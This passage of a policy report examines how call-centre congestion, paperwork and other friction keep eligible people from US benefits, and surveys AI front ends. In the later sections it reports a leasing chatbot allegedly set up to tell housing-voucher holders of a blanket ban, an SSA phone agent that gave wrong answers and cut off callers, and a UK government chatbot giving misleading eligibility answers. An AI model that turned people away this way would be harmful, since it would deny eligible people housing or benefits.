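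Daw and colleagues believe this was the first time a court had found that an operational system, such as a call centre, violated due process. They call the problem "emergent arbitrariness" because they attribute it to congestion rather than an explicit rule. Congestion did determine who got through, but the automatic refusal on day 30 was an explicit rule, which the state could have changed without hiring anyone.

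In March 2025, callers to Missouri's benefits interview line still waited about 50 minutes on average, and the system turned away 50,488 calls. In May, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri ordered the state to ensure that 90% of callers waited no more than 20 minutes and to reduce refusals for missed interviews to 20% of applications. The judge also barred the state from refusing applicants who had made "reasonable attempts" to interview, such as those whom the line had turned away more than once. This last rule would have protected applicants even if waits stayed the same. Missouri could probably have applied it using its own call records, since callers had to enter a case number or Social Security number.

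Missouri appealed, objecting in its brief that the relief went far beyond what the plaintiffs needed. At a hearing in April 2026, it argued that they had no standing to sue, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. In August, the Eighth Circuit affirmed the 2024 judgment in part, reversed it in part, vacated the injunction and sent the case back (Judge Shepherd, 2026, *Holmes v. Bax*). The court held that Empower Missouri had no standing, because it had only spent money opposing the state's practices and didn't help applicants with interviews. Holmes and another applicant, Davis, could bring due process claims because the state had refused them food assistance to which they were entitled. Someone who gave up before applying could not point to such a refusal.

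The appeal ended the legal force of the 20-minute standard and the "reasonable attempts" rule, so lawyers relying on the 2024 ruling now have to check each claim against the appeal. The ruling is still one of the best records of how a phone line can keep eligible people from benefits.

### How many refusals are procedural?

The best-known figure from the Missouri case is that about half of denials were procedural. One passage of the 2024 ruling gives this as a share of denials in July 2023, and another gives it as a share of applications in an unnamed month of that year. If a state denies 500 of 1,000 applications, and 250 of those denials are for missed interviews, procedural denials are 50% of denials but only 25% of applications.

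The same confusion may affect the 2025 order. It gives the March 2025 figure as 48.22% of applications, although the court had told the state to report a percentage of denials. If the figure was a share of denials, and the state refused half of all applicants, about 24% of applications failed for this reason. Missouri would have been fairly close to the court's 20% limit instead of far above it. Benefit Bull's guide has a similar problem with its Los Angeles figure for missed interviews, which is more than a third of applications in the text but more than a third of denials in the page's summary.

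Procedural losses are common in other programmes and at other stages. Benefit Bull, citing the health policy organisation KFF, reports that more than 25 million people lost Medicaid when states rechecked every case after the pandemic, and that 69% of these losses were procedural. It also cites an Urban Institute finding that 13% of working-age adults in SNAP households lost benefits in one year because of recertification paperwork, compared with 8% who lost them because the state found them ineligible.

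Even a correct percentage doesn't show how many eligible people friction keeps out, because some people skip an interview after finding a job that makes them ineligible. In San Francisco, 85% of households that failed to recertify and stayed off SNAP for a year had wages below the programme's gross income limit at the time. That suggests many still qualified, but wage records miss other income, such as self-employment earnings. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing similar groups, so their smaller numbers deserve more weight than the shares of denials.

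### Why a congested line stays congested

Federal guidance for SNAP call centres mentions a standard staffing formula called Erlang-A. The formula assumes that callers who hang up never come back, so each person who gives up shortens the line for everyone else. Daw and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong for SNAP, where people need the interview and call again. They built a queueing model in which abandoned calls add to later call volume.

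Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 new people call each day, staff answer 700 calls, and 80% of the people who don't get through try again the next day. On the first day, 300 people don't get through and 240 of them call again, so the second day brings 1,240 calls. The number of daily calls keeps growing until it levels off at 2,200.

| Calls answered | Total calls | Unanswered | Redial next day | Give up |
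|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 850 | 1,600 | 750 | 600 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering 150 more calls a day halves the number of people who give up and reduces the load by 600 calls a day. A manager who saw 2,200 calls a day might conclude that the centre needed three times its staff, though answering 1,000 would be enough. Redialling doesn't help callers as a group. If only half of those who didn't get through redialled, the load would settle at 1,300 calls a day, but 300 people would still give up each day because staff would answer 300 fewer people than call for the first time.

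Daw and colleagues' full model adds people who wait days before redialling, people who must call back because the first conversation didn't finish their case, and recipients who return to recertify. When the line is overloaded, the result has a simple form:

people who give up each day = new callers − successful calls that aren't recertifications

An agency can therefore reduce the losses by hiring staff, shortening calls, finishing more cases in one call or asking people to recertify less often. By the model's estimate, Missouri would need to shorten calls by 75% to keep waits under two minutes with its current staff, or by half with 50 more staff.

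The estimates come from four call centres' daily reports, which emerged in the lawsuit. One centre received about 2,930 calls a day, but only about 620 of them were from new callers, by the model's estimate. The centre had 52 staff and would have needed 125 to get the average wait below a minute according to Erlang-A, or 194 according to the new model.

The evidence is much weaker for the paper's claim that Erlang-A can recommend up to 84% too few staff. That figure comes from a centre where callers waited about four minutes. Its staff could have handled roughly 840 calls of average length in a nine-hour day, but it received only 228, so redialling can hardly have caused the waits. At the other badly congested centre, the two methods' staffing recommendations differed by less than 10%.

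Some of the model's inputs are also guesses. The reports don't track redials, so Daw and colleagues tried a range of plausible rates. They assume that households recertify every six months and suggest extending this to a year, but the Eighth Circuit describes recertification in Missouri as typically annual already. These problems make the staffing numbers less reliable than the basic mechanism, which requires only that too few calls are answered and that people call again.

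### What carries over to AI front ends

None of these studies tested a modern chatbot or AI phone agent, but the phone-line arithmetic should still apply because it doesn't depend on what kind of system people meet first. In the example with 700 answered calls, suppose a chatbot fully deals with 150 of the 1,000 new callers. The load falls from 2,200 to 1,450, and the number who give up falls from 300 to 150, as it would if 150 more calls were answered. But if those 150 people still have the problem and phone a week later, the load climbs back to 2,200 even though the chatbot's containment rate still looks excellent.

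Only state staff may interview SNAP applicants, so an AI tool can at most answer simple questions in their place, book appointments or help people prepare their documents, which might shorten the interview. Missouri's website had a chatbot that could book appointments, but when Davis twice tried to complete her interview through the department's chat feature, it directed her to the call centre each time. The ruling doesn't make clear whether software or staff answered her.

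The San Francisco result probably also carries over, at least in direction. Households there lost benefits because a missed step left too little time to recover before a deadline. A chatbot that tells Denise to collect all her payslips before filing similarly leaves her less time. One that reminds her about the interview and reschedules it if she misses it leaves her more, and the Los Angeles and Boulder experiments give good reason to expect that to help.

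The sizes of these effects may not carry over to AI systems. The 22% fall in San Francisco applies to existing recipients with a fixed monthly deadline, and Indiana's 15% comes from a 2007 system that went wrong in several ways at once. An AI agent that answers immediately would remove the first wait, which did much of the harm in Missouri, although callers might then queue for a human instead. It could also wrongly tell people that they don't qualify, a problem these studies barely address. Someone who gets that answer quickly and confidently has no reason to call again, whereas people who can't get through know they haven't been helped, and most of them try again.

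## Whom does friction turn away?

If friction keeps a tenth of eligible people from a benefit, the harm depends on how much those people needed it. Economists have argued since at least the early 1980s about whether friction is more likely to turn away people who have little need for a benefit or those who need it most. The evidence is mixed, partly because the studies looked at different hassles and measured need differently.

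### The case for making people wait

Economists call a hassle that people must get through to receive a benefit an "ordeal". Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, summarise the best-known argument for ordeals, which Nichols and Zeckhauser made in 1982. A government wants to help people who can't earn much, but it can't see how much anyone could earn. If it pays everyone with a low income, some people who could earn more will work less in order to qualify. An ordeal can deter them, because a person with a high wage gives up more pay by spending an hour in a queue.

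Suppose a benefit is worth $100 to each of two people, one of whom could earn $30 an hour and the other $10. To wait in a four-hour queue, the first person would give up $120 in earnings and the second $40, so only the second applies. The queue wastes four hours of the second person's time, but the government doesn't have to investigate anyone to avoid paying the higher earner.

This works only under certain conditions:

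- The government can't cheaply identify the people it wants to help.
- The ordeal costs those people less than it costs everyone else.
- People judge correctly what the benefit is worth and what applying will cost them.
- The money saved is worth more than the time that successful applicants waste.

Kleven and Kopczuk (2011) applied similar reasoning to programmes that collect a lot of information, such as disability benefits. Detailed questions help officials tell who qualifies, but they also make applying harder, so some eligible people give up. A government might reasonably accept that loss in return for fewer wrong decisions, but only where officials use the answers.

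### When the ordeal costs needy people more

The second condition is the easiest to doubt. In an online appendix, Deshpande and Li show with a simple model that the same economic reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. People apply if the benefit, minus the cost of applying, is worth more to them than working. They differ in how much they like to work, and the model spreads these preferences evenly over the same range for able and disabled people. When applying gets harder:

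share of a group that stops applying = added cost for that group ÷ range of preferences

The range is the same for both groups, so the group with the larger added burden loses more applicants. That may be the able group if the hassle takes time, or the disabled group if it demands reading and concentration.

Suppose the government in the earlier example replaces the queue with a confusing form. The higher earner finishes it in two hours, at a cost of $60. The lower earner, who reads poorly and has nobody to ask, needs 12 hours, at a cost of $120, so now only the higher earner applies.

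Behavioural economists think this is common. Mullainathan and Shafir (2013) describe poverty as a "bandwidth tax", meaning that it uses up attention and makes people more likely to miss things well worth doing. A low wage doesn't necessarily make someone's time easier to spare, either. Denise could lose a whole shift by attending an interview during working hours.

People may also misjudge the benefit. If the lower earner thinks it is worth only $30, even the original $40 queue will deter them, although they would have gained $60.

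### What happened when governments added a hurdle

The US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices in the years after 2000. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits, but examiners elsewhere decide who is disabled enough to qualify. A closure therefore changes the help people get with applying, while the same examiners still make the audited decision.

The agency was more likely to close offices with fewer applications and other offices nearby, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they measured consistently predicted when an office would close, and applications in the two sets of areas had followed parallel trends before the closures.

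Deshpande and Li found that after a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. In a typical zip code, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer recipients per quarter. So nearly four-fifths of the missing applications would probably have succeeded, compared with about 55% of applications in the comparison areas. If the closures had mostly deterred people who didn't qualify, recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

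Applications fell most among people with conditions of middling severity. They fell by 34% among people whom examiners refuse at first but who win on appeal, and by 17% among people approved at once whose conditions might improve. They fell by only 3% among people with the most severe, lasting conditions, and by 5% among people who never win. Deshpande and Li suggest that the most severely disabled people keep going because they are almost certain to succeed. Many people with the weakest claims also have few skills and poor job prospects, so the benefit is still worth pursuing.

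Here, applications fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and by 4% among those who had earned more than $25,000. They fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Under the queueing argument, people whose time is worth the most should have dropped out first.

Deshpande and Li estimate that congestion at neighbouring offices explains 54% of the lost applications and longer drives explain 4%. Applications also fell by about 5% in areas whose own office stayed open but took on people from a closed one.

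Deshpande and Li assume that closures didn't change how examiners classified applicants, but field office staff also collect medical records for the examiners. If closures left those records less complete, some of the 16% fall came from weaker applications rather than from people who never applied. The front end would still have caused the fall, but the remedy would be different.

In Massachusetts, a much smaller hurdle after the eligibility decision did more harm. The state offered free health insurance to adults below the poverty line who had no other coverage. Applicants filled in a six-page form and, if they qualified, received a letter asking them to choose a plan. At first the state picked a plan for anyone who didn't reply within 14 days. In the 2010 financial year it stopped to save money, and people who didn't reply got no insurance.

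*Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2025) found that new enrolment in health insurance fell by 33% among the poorest group after a state stopped enrolling them automatically. Enrolment didn't change among people with slightly higher incomes, whom the state had never enrolled automatically. Enrolment among the poorest group recovered when the state briefly brought the policy back and fell again when the policy ended, so a coincidence is unlikely. An audit of eligibility decisions would have counted everyone who missed out on coverage this way as approved.

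Those who hadn't replied were 33% less likely to have a chronic illness than those who chose a plan, and their medical care cost 44% less per month. Judged by medical need, this ordeal turned away the right people. But they were also poorer and more likely to live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

Shepard and Wagner also argue that turning away healthy people is a poor way to save money, because they cost little to insure. Suppose insurance is worth $600 a month to a sick person and costs the state $650, while for a healthy person it is worth $150 and costs $100. The healthy person values insurance less and is more likely to give up, but only the healthy person's insurance is worth more than it costs. In Shepard and Wagner's main estimate, the Massachusetts ordeal likewise tended to turn away the people whose insurance was worth more relative to its cost. If society values a dollar of benefit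 to these enrollees at more than about $1.30, the best policy is to enrol everyone.

These conclusions are less certain than the 33% fall. Nobody paid for this insurance, so Shepard and Wagner had to estimate its value from the choices of people with higher incomes who did pay.

### What happened when someone lowered the hurdle

In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over who had Medicaid and probably qualified for SNAP but weren't receiving it. They randomly divided these people into three groups. The first group got a letter and a reminder postcard that said they probably qualified and gave the state's phone number. The second got nearly the same letter, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped with documents. The third got nothing.

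Within nine months, 6% of people who were sent no letter had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only a letter and 18% of those whose letter also offered help. About 30% of people in each letter group called in response, so the extra seven percentage points probably came from the help itself. The state refused roughly a quarter of applications in every group, so refusal rates alone would not have shown the difference in enrollment.

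People who enrolled after receiving a letter or an offer of help were less needy than those who enrolled without either. SNAP pays more to poorer households, and the average monthly benefit was $146 for enrollees who received neither, $115 for those sent a letter and $101 for those offered help. The prompted enrollees also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's prediction, because making enrollment easier mostly brought in people with less need.

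Despite the lower average, more than twice as many of the poorest people got food assistance when help was offered, even though they made up a smaller share of enrollees. About 26 in every 1,000 people offered help enrolled and received $194 a month, the maximum for a person living alone, compared with about 12 in every 1,000 people offered nothing.

Getting the help also took effort, since people had to open a letter and make a call. The 70% who didn't call were needier than the callers on every measure that Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used. Help that didn't depend on a letter might have reached a different group.

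Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people underestimate what they would gain from applying, and that needier people underestimate it more. If so, the standard theory's assumption that people judge the benefit correctly is false, and enrolling them does more good than the theory predicts. It would also mean that the letters would have done considerably more good if they had brought in needier people.

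### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as need. In Massachusetts, the people turned away were healthier but poorer, so the ordeal looks well targeted if need means illness but badly targeted if it means poverty. A small benefit can also mean different things in different programmes. Shepard and Wagner point out that hassles tend to screen out people with small benefits in both SNAP and the Earned Income Tax Credit. In SNAP, these people generally have higher incomes, while in the tax credit they generally have lower incomes and no children.

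Who gets turned away also depends on the kind of hassle. Alatas and colleagues (2016) found that making Indonesian households apply in person for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, screened out richer households. In the United States, closing a disability office took away help with a difficult form from people who were often ill. Applying in person resembles the queue in the earlier example, and losing help with paperwork resembles the form.

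Whom friction turns away also depends on who is still trying to enrol. The Pennsylvania experiment covered people who hadn't enrolled under the existing rules, and it reached those who would respond to a letter. The office closures affected people who would otherwise have applied with help from staff. Removing friction and adding it can therefore affect enrolment among quite different people.

Indiana's failed automation produced both patterns. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, it turned away less needy people when they first applied but needier people when they had to prove they still qualified. Less needy people made up more of the losses overall, so the total alone would not have shown the harm to needy people already receiving benefits.

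### Who gained from Virginia's online portal?

Of these studies, the closest to an AI front end is about CommonHelp, Virginia's online benefits portal. Until October 2012, Virginians applied for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF through a local office, with roughly one in each county. They could post the paper form but had to return to the office to verify documents. The state then launched CommonHelp, which suggested programmes and guided people through an application in plain language. Paper applications remained available. From January 2015, people could also upload documents and complete the whole process from home.

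In *Who Benefits from Digitizing Public Programs?*, Cholli and Wu (2026) compared zip codes at different distances from the office, because the portal opened across the state at once and left no places without it. The portal saves a long journey for someone who lives 20 miles from the office, but almost no travel for someone next door. If it helps by saving journeys, enrolment should rise more in distant zip codes after the launch.

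Cholli and Wu compared zip codes within the same county before and after the launch, so that differences between rural and urban counties wouldn't distort the result. The method assumes that, without the launch, enrolment near the office and far from it would have followed the same proportional trend. The trends matched before the launch and separated soon after.

The number of programmes that people received rose by an extra 1.7% among children and 2.0% among adults under 65 for every ten miles between their home and the office. Across the state, this adds up to a modest gain of just over 1% for each group. The effect on adults under 65 grew to more than 5% per ten miles once people could upload documents.

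Among people aged 65 and over, the estimate was 0.1% per ten miles, indistinguishable from zero. Their enrolment had plenty of room to rise, since fewer than 30% of low-income Virginians in this age group received SNAP, and living far from an office reduced their enrolment about as much as it did for younger people. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, since many older people in Pennsylvania responded to letters and phone help. In Virginia, even older people who had used these programmes before didn't respond to the portal.

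Cholli and Wu think the main reason is internet access. Only 10% to 40% of low-income older Virginians had high-speed internet in 2013, depending on age. The portal's effect for all ages together was 2.2% per ten miles in counties with better broadband and an insignificant 0.3% elsewhere. They also split the population into six groups by age and county broadband, and predicted each group's digital access by multiplying the share of low-income people with internet access by the share of households in the county with fast broadband. These predictions account for about 84% of the variation in the portal's effects across the six groups.

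Lack of internet access is probably a large part of the explanation, but the 84% doesn't prove that it is nearly the whole explanation. Six points can fall close to a line fairly easily, and the broadband share takes only two values, 0.1 and 0.6. By construction, each age group's predicted access is six times higher in the better-connected counties, so the fit depends heavily on differences between counties. Older people also have more trouble with eyesight and memory, which would make a website harder to use even with a good connection.

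The study also doesn't rule out an effect on older people. The 95% confidence interval for them runs from about −1.8% to 2.0% per ten miles, although a direct test does find a difference from younger adults (p = 0.03). And because the method compares distant places with near ones, it can't detect a benefit that reached everyone equally. For example, if younger people moved online and queues got shorter at every office, older people could have benefited without the study detecting it.

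### A higher total with a wider gap

Virginia's portal appears to have raised total enrolment while leaving older people further behind. An AI front end could do the same. Suppose 1,000 people under 65 and 1,000 people over 65 qualify for a benefit, and the agency introduces an AI assistant. In each version below, the total number of recipients rises by 8%.

| | Under 65 | Over 65 | Total | Older rate ÷ younger rate |
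|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both groups gain equally | 640 | 440 | 1,080 | 0.69 |
| Only younger people gain | 680 | 400 | 1,080 | 0.59 |
| Younger people gain, older people lose | 720 | 360 | 1,080 | 0.50 |

An agency that reported only the 8% rise couldn't tell which of these had happened.

People can disagree about whether the outcome in the third row is unfair. Nobody lost a benefit, and 80 more people have one, so scrapping the assistant to narrow the gap would hurt younger people without helping anyone older. A better response is to add a channel that older people will use, and the Pennsylvania experiment suggests that letters and phone help are good candidates. The outcome in the fourth row is harder to defend. It could happen if the agency took the higher total as a reason to close offices or cut phone staff.

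Cholli and Wu expect AI tools to make the uneven effects of online services worse, but they didn't test any. A website chatbot would miss people who aren't online, just as the portal did. An AI phone agent wouldn't require internet access, so it might reach some of them, provided it understood different callers equally well.

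## What has happened where AI answers the public first?

Cholli and Wu had no AI tool to study, but several are now in use. A US landlord's chatbot answered people looking for apartments, an AI agent answers calls to the national phone line of the Social Security Administration (SSA), and a chatbot in a UK government app answers questions about tax and benefits. In UK asylum cases, officials can read an AI summary of the interview before they decide. The records of these four cases cover what the systems told people, how many calls they took and some of their mistakes. None of the records measures how much the AI changed the number of eligible people who received a benefit or a home.

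### The Harbor Group leasing chatbot

Liz Richardson, a Black woman, wanted to rent an apartment at Northgate Court in Wheeling, near Chicago, using a Housing Choice Voucher. These vouchers, often called Section 8, are government subsidies that help low-income tenants pay rent. Harbor Group, which managed the complex, had an AI leasing agent on its website. According to Open Communities (2024), a local fair housing nonprofit, the agent told Richardson that Harbor wouldn't accept her voucher.

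Richardson complained to Open Communities, which spent more than six months investigating what the chatbot told voucher holders at over 100 Harbor properties. In September 2023, Richardson and the nonprofit sued Harbor, the chatbot's supplier PERQ and others in federal court. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleges that the companies programmed the chatbot to detect voucher holders and tell them about a blanket ban on vouchers, which turned people away before they could apply.

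The suit relied on the federal Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination by race, sex, disability and some other traits but doesn't mention how a tenant pays rent. The plaintiffs therefore argued that a ban on vouchers mainly affects Black renters. According to Open Communities, Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

Those percentages describe the people a ban turns away. An auditor who looked only at the people who get past the chatbot could miss the problem. Suppose 10% of Black apartment-seekers have a voucher, compared with 1% of everyone else. The ban lets through 90% of the first group and 99% of the second. The disparate impact ratio is then 0.91, well above 0.80, even though the ban turns away Black apartment-seekers at ten times the rate of everyone else.

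The parties settled in January 2024 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Evanston Now, a local news site, reports its main terms:

- Harbor agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income. For two years it would report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities.
- PERQ agreed not to supply any client with an AI leasing service that automatically denies housing to voucher holders in breach of the Act.
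- Open Communities would help both companies write better replies for the chatbot.

The defendants admitted no wrongdoing and said they settled only to avoid the cost of more litigation. The financial terms are confidential. Richardson now lives elsewhere.

PERQ's promise may matter most, because it also covers landlords who weren't part of the case. Harbor's reports would leave out anyone who gave up after a chat, but a rise in applications from voucher holders would still be a useful sign that the replies had changed.

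The case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the detailed account comes from the side that sued. That account doesn't include how many voucher holders used the chatbot or how many would otherwise have got an apartment. If Harbor did have a blanket ban, its human staff would presumably have refused the same people later. The ban would have caused most of the harm, and the chatbot would have made the refusals faster and more consistent. The chatbot also told people about the ban in writing, which probably made the pattern easier to investigate than if staff had told them over the phone.

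### What the Social Security phone agent does

The US Social Security Administration introduced its AI phone agent in April 2025, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. A virtual operator now answers calls to the national 800 number and asks how it can help. Callers can say "agent" to ask for a person.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit that Senator Elizabeth Warren requested, describes the agent as a chatbot with answers to 74 frequently asked questions. The chatbot is part of a larger automated system that also lets callers check a claim's status or order a replacement Medicare card.

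In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, Marcela Escobar-Alava, the Social Security Administration's (SSA) chief information officer under President Biden, says her team worked on a similar bot but held it back. They wanted to clean up the policy information it relied on so that its answers would be accurate and consistent. John McGing, a former SSA employee, told KFF Health News that he called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The new bot kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked until something went wrong and it put him through to a person.

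### How many calls does it handle?

In July 2025 the agency said the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls. The inspector general's audit gives a similar figure of 37%, or about 35 million of 94 million calls, for the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025). But the 37% covers the whole automated system, including tasks that don't need AI, and the AI agent started about halfway through the year.

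The Social Security Administration also overcounted because, until April 2025, it counted automated responses instead of calls. A caller who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office could count twice. The agency's table for October 2025 to April 2026 should avoid this problem. It shows that self-service on the 800 number served 13.2 million callers, which is 27% of the calls received, or 37% of the callers served.

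The latest figure is from October 2026, when the Social Security Administration reported that call routing and voice automation handled 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). This may be higher than the 27% figure because it is a percentage of callers served, or because it includes calls that software only routed to the right person. The statement doesn't explain the difference.

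All of these figures are containment rates or close to them, so they don't measure how many callers got what they needed. SSA offers a survey after calls with its employees, and 87% of people who answered it in fiscal year 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. It doesn't offer that survey to callers who deal only with the automated system. To give feedback, they have to find a form on the website.

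Between May and September 2025, the line served 25.6 million callers, and another 3.8 million hung up inside the automated system without giving a response or completing a task. This second group is narrowly defined, so a caller who received an irrelevant answer and gave up may have counted as served.

### How long do callers wait?

SSA's preferred measure, the "average speed of answer", fell from 28 minutes in the 2024 fiscal year to 5.6 minutes in 2026, according to the October statement. The inspector general confirmed that the agency had calculated its published 2025 figures correctly, but also explained what they leave out.

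If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers a callback. Anyone who accepts straight away counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. In the 2025 fiscal year, 23.8 million callers got a callback after an average of 109 minutes, and another 9.3 million stayed on the line for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

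A rough calculation shows how much difference the zeros make:

- With callbacks counted as zero, the average is (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1, or about 17 minutes. This is close to the 15.9 minutes that the agency reported.
- With the real callback times, it is (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1, or about 95 minutes.

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so there is a case for reporting the two separately. But someone like Denise may be with a client when the callback comes. If she misses three attempts, the system drops her request. The agency also cancels any callbacks that staff haven't made by the end of the day, and those callers have to start again.

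Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service because the caller hung up, the callback failed or the lines were full. People who gave up in the queue had typically waited 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month.

The service got much faster during 2025, even with callbacks included. Average time on hold fell from 100 minutes in January to 19 in September, and the average callback time fell from 152 minutes to 62. If callers chose callbacks at the same rate all year, the full wait fell from about 137 minutes to 50, which is still far longer than the seven minutes the agency reported for September.

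Nobody can repeat this calculation for 2026 from the regular public figures. CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from a left-leaning think tank, reports that SSA no longer publishes hold and callback times. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that such numbers might discourage people from calling. He has a point, but without them it is harder for people outside the agency to tell whether waits have got shorter.

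### Did the AI agent shorten the wait?

The inspector general credits the improvement to a new phone platform, which includes the AI agent, and to staff reassignments. The monthly figures make it hard to credit much of the improvement to the agent alone.

| Month in 2025 | Average speed of answer (minutes) | Staff available for calls | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 29.7 | 4,518 | A new benefits law brought in extra calls |
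| March | 19.7 | 4,361 | |
| April | 16.7 | 4,189 | SSA introduced the AI agent |
| June | 13.3 | 4,052 | |
| July | 7.5 | 5,032 | About 1,000 field office staff joined the phone line |
| September | 7.0 | 4,899 | |

The wait had fallen by a third before SSA launched the agent, and it fell by nearly half in the month when the extra staff started. The agent may have helped by handling simple questions, but SSA launched it nationally, and no hold-out group appears in the audit.

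Later official figures fit a mix of the two explanations. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the 800 number served 13 million more callers than in the same months two years earlier. Employees served about half of them and self-service the rest. At local field offices, staff spoke to 20% fewer callers, while the number served by self-service rose from zero to 5.7 million. Automation accounts for about three-quarters of the overall increase in callers served across both kinds of phone line.

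Meanwhile, SSA's full-time permanent staff fell from 56,645 in the 2024 fiscal year to 48,430 in April 2026. Using federal personnel data, CBPP counts a loss of about 7,500 employees of all kinds in the year to January 2026. It argues that moving people to the phones has delayed other work. Field office employees don't serve visitors on days when they answer national calls. SSA told the inspector general that it had found no major problems in its field offices as a result, but the audit didn't test this.

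The Social Security Administration's press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), stresses that the metrics were accurate and the service better. Warren told Nextgov that the audit proved Bisignano had lied about waiting times. The audit supports both the agency's claim that waits fell and the complaint that a typical caller waited far longer than the headline number, but it does not conclude that anyone lied.

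### What people who help claimants report

Nearly everything above is based on the agency's own data, which the inspector general checked for 2025, apart from the staffing numbers. Evidence about what happens to callers comes mostly from people who help them.

AARP called the line about 25 times in autumn 2025 and says its test wasn't scientific. On some calls the agent couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. A wrong answer to that kind of question cost the woman in *Hansen* months of payments. On other calls the agent confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which has different rules and is for people with very little money.

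Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that the agent had cut off some clients after classifying their question as answered. One client asked whether SSA had processed a request about an overpayment, and the agent gave information about a railway pension programme instead. Dama also said the agent had improved dramatically since its launch, so a test from 2025 may not reflect how it works now.

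*In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) covers the agency more broadly, drawing on interviews with 52 specialists at 32 organisations that help people get disability benefits. The specialists said that access had worsened in 2025 and that the burden fell hardest on people with little internet access, unstable housing, or psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities. Its recommendations include letting callers bypass the automated system and reach a person.

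Savin and colleagues finished their interviews in September 2025, only weeks after phone waits began to fall sharply. They note that the interviews provide no direct evidence about people without a representative, who may be having an even harder time.

A May 2026 survey shows that problems remained after the waits fell. National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR's *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) reports 187 responses from advocates and claimants' representatives. More than 70% said they needed three or more contacts on average to resolve a client's issue. Many complained that the system routed calls for one field office to another, where staff couldn't act on the case. An agent or routing system can therefore answer callers faster without bringing them closer to a result.

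These respondents mostly call about difficult cases, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show that the number of contacts has risen. It also provides little information about the AI agent itself.

An Urban Institute analysis that Savin and colleagues cite comes closest to measuring an outcome. It found that disability applications fell by 7% in the year to July 2025. The fall is consistent with people giving up before they applied. But the AI agent was in use for only the last few months of that year, and SSA was also losing staff and changing its rules for office visits. The number of people who wanted to apply may have changed too.

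### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government launched GOV.UK Chat in its mobile app in May 2026. It answers questions in ordinary language using the government's website, which has more than 80,000 pages. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) lists childcare support, tax, apprenticeships, pensions, driving and housing schemes among its topics. The chatbot links to the original guidance and isn't designed to give personal advice. It could therefore explain who qualifies for a benefit, but users would still have to work out whether they qualify.

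The chatbot could make it much easier for people who can use it to find out what support they qualify for. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* cites an estimate by the firm Policy in Practice that about £24 billion of benefits and other support goes unclaimed in the UK each year, partly because people don't realise they qualify. Josephine McCartney, who runs the charity The Childhood Trust, told Big Issue that asking a chatbot might also carry less stigma than asking a person.

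At launch, however, the chatbot worked only in English and only in the app, which needs a fairly recent phone. Like Virginia's portal, it will probably first help people who have good digital access. Lizzie Cho, the head of a London charity, expects it to be great for many people but to miss those in the most urgent need. They can still use the helpline.

Tax expert Dan Neidle tested it and found misleading answers, reportedly including wrong information about the thresholds for tax-free childcare. An error that makes the scheme sound too strict is harder to notice than one that makes it sound too generous, because the parents it puts off never apply. Amnesty International UK was similarly concerned that answers might dissuade people from claiming social security.

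Between a limited release in March and the full launch in May, 7,800 people asked the chatbot roughly 15,000 questions. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, so the chatbot had little chance to affect take-up in that period. The government says its research suggests the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries. It also says it tested the system extensively with users and with the UK's AI Security Institute. Horton's account of the launch gives no accuracy rate from those tests and no count of people who went on to claim anything.

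### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI later in the process. Asylum seekers don't talk to its tools, and a human caseworker decides each claim. But one tool summarises the asylum interview transcript, which can change what the caseworker notices. A second tool answers caseworkers' questions about policy on the claimant's country.

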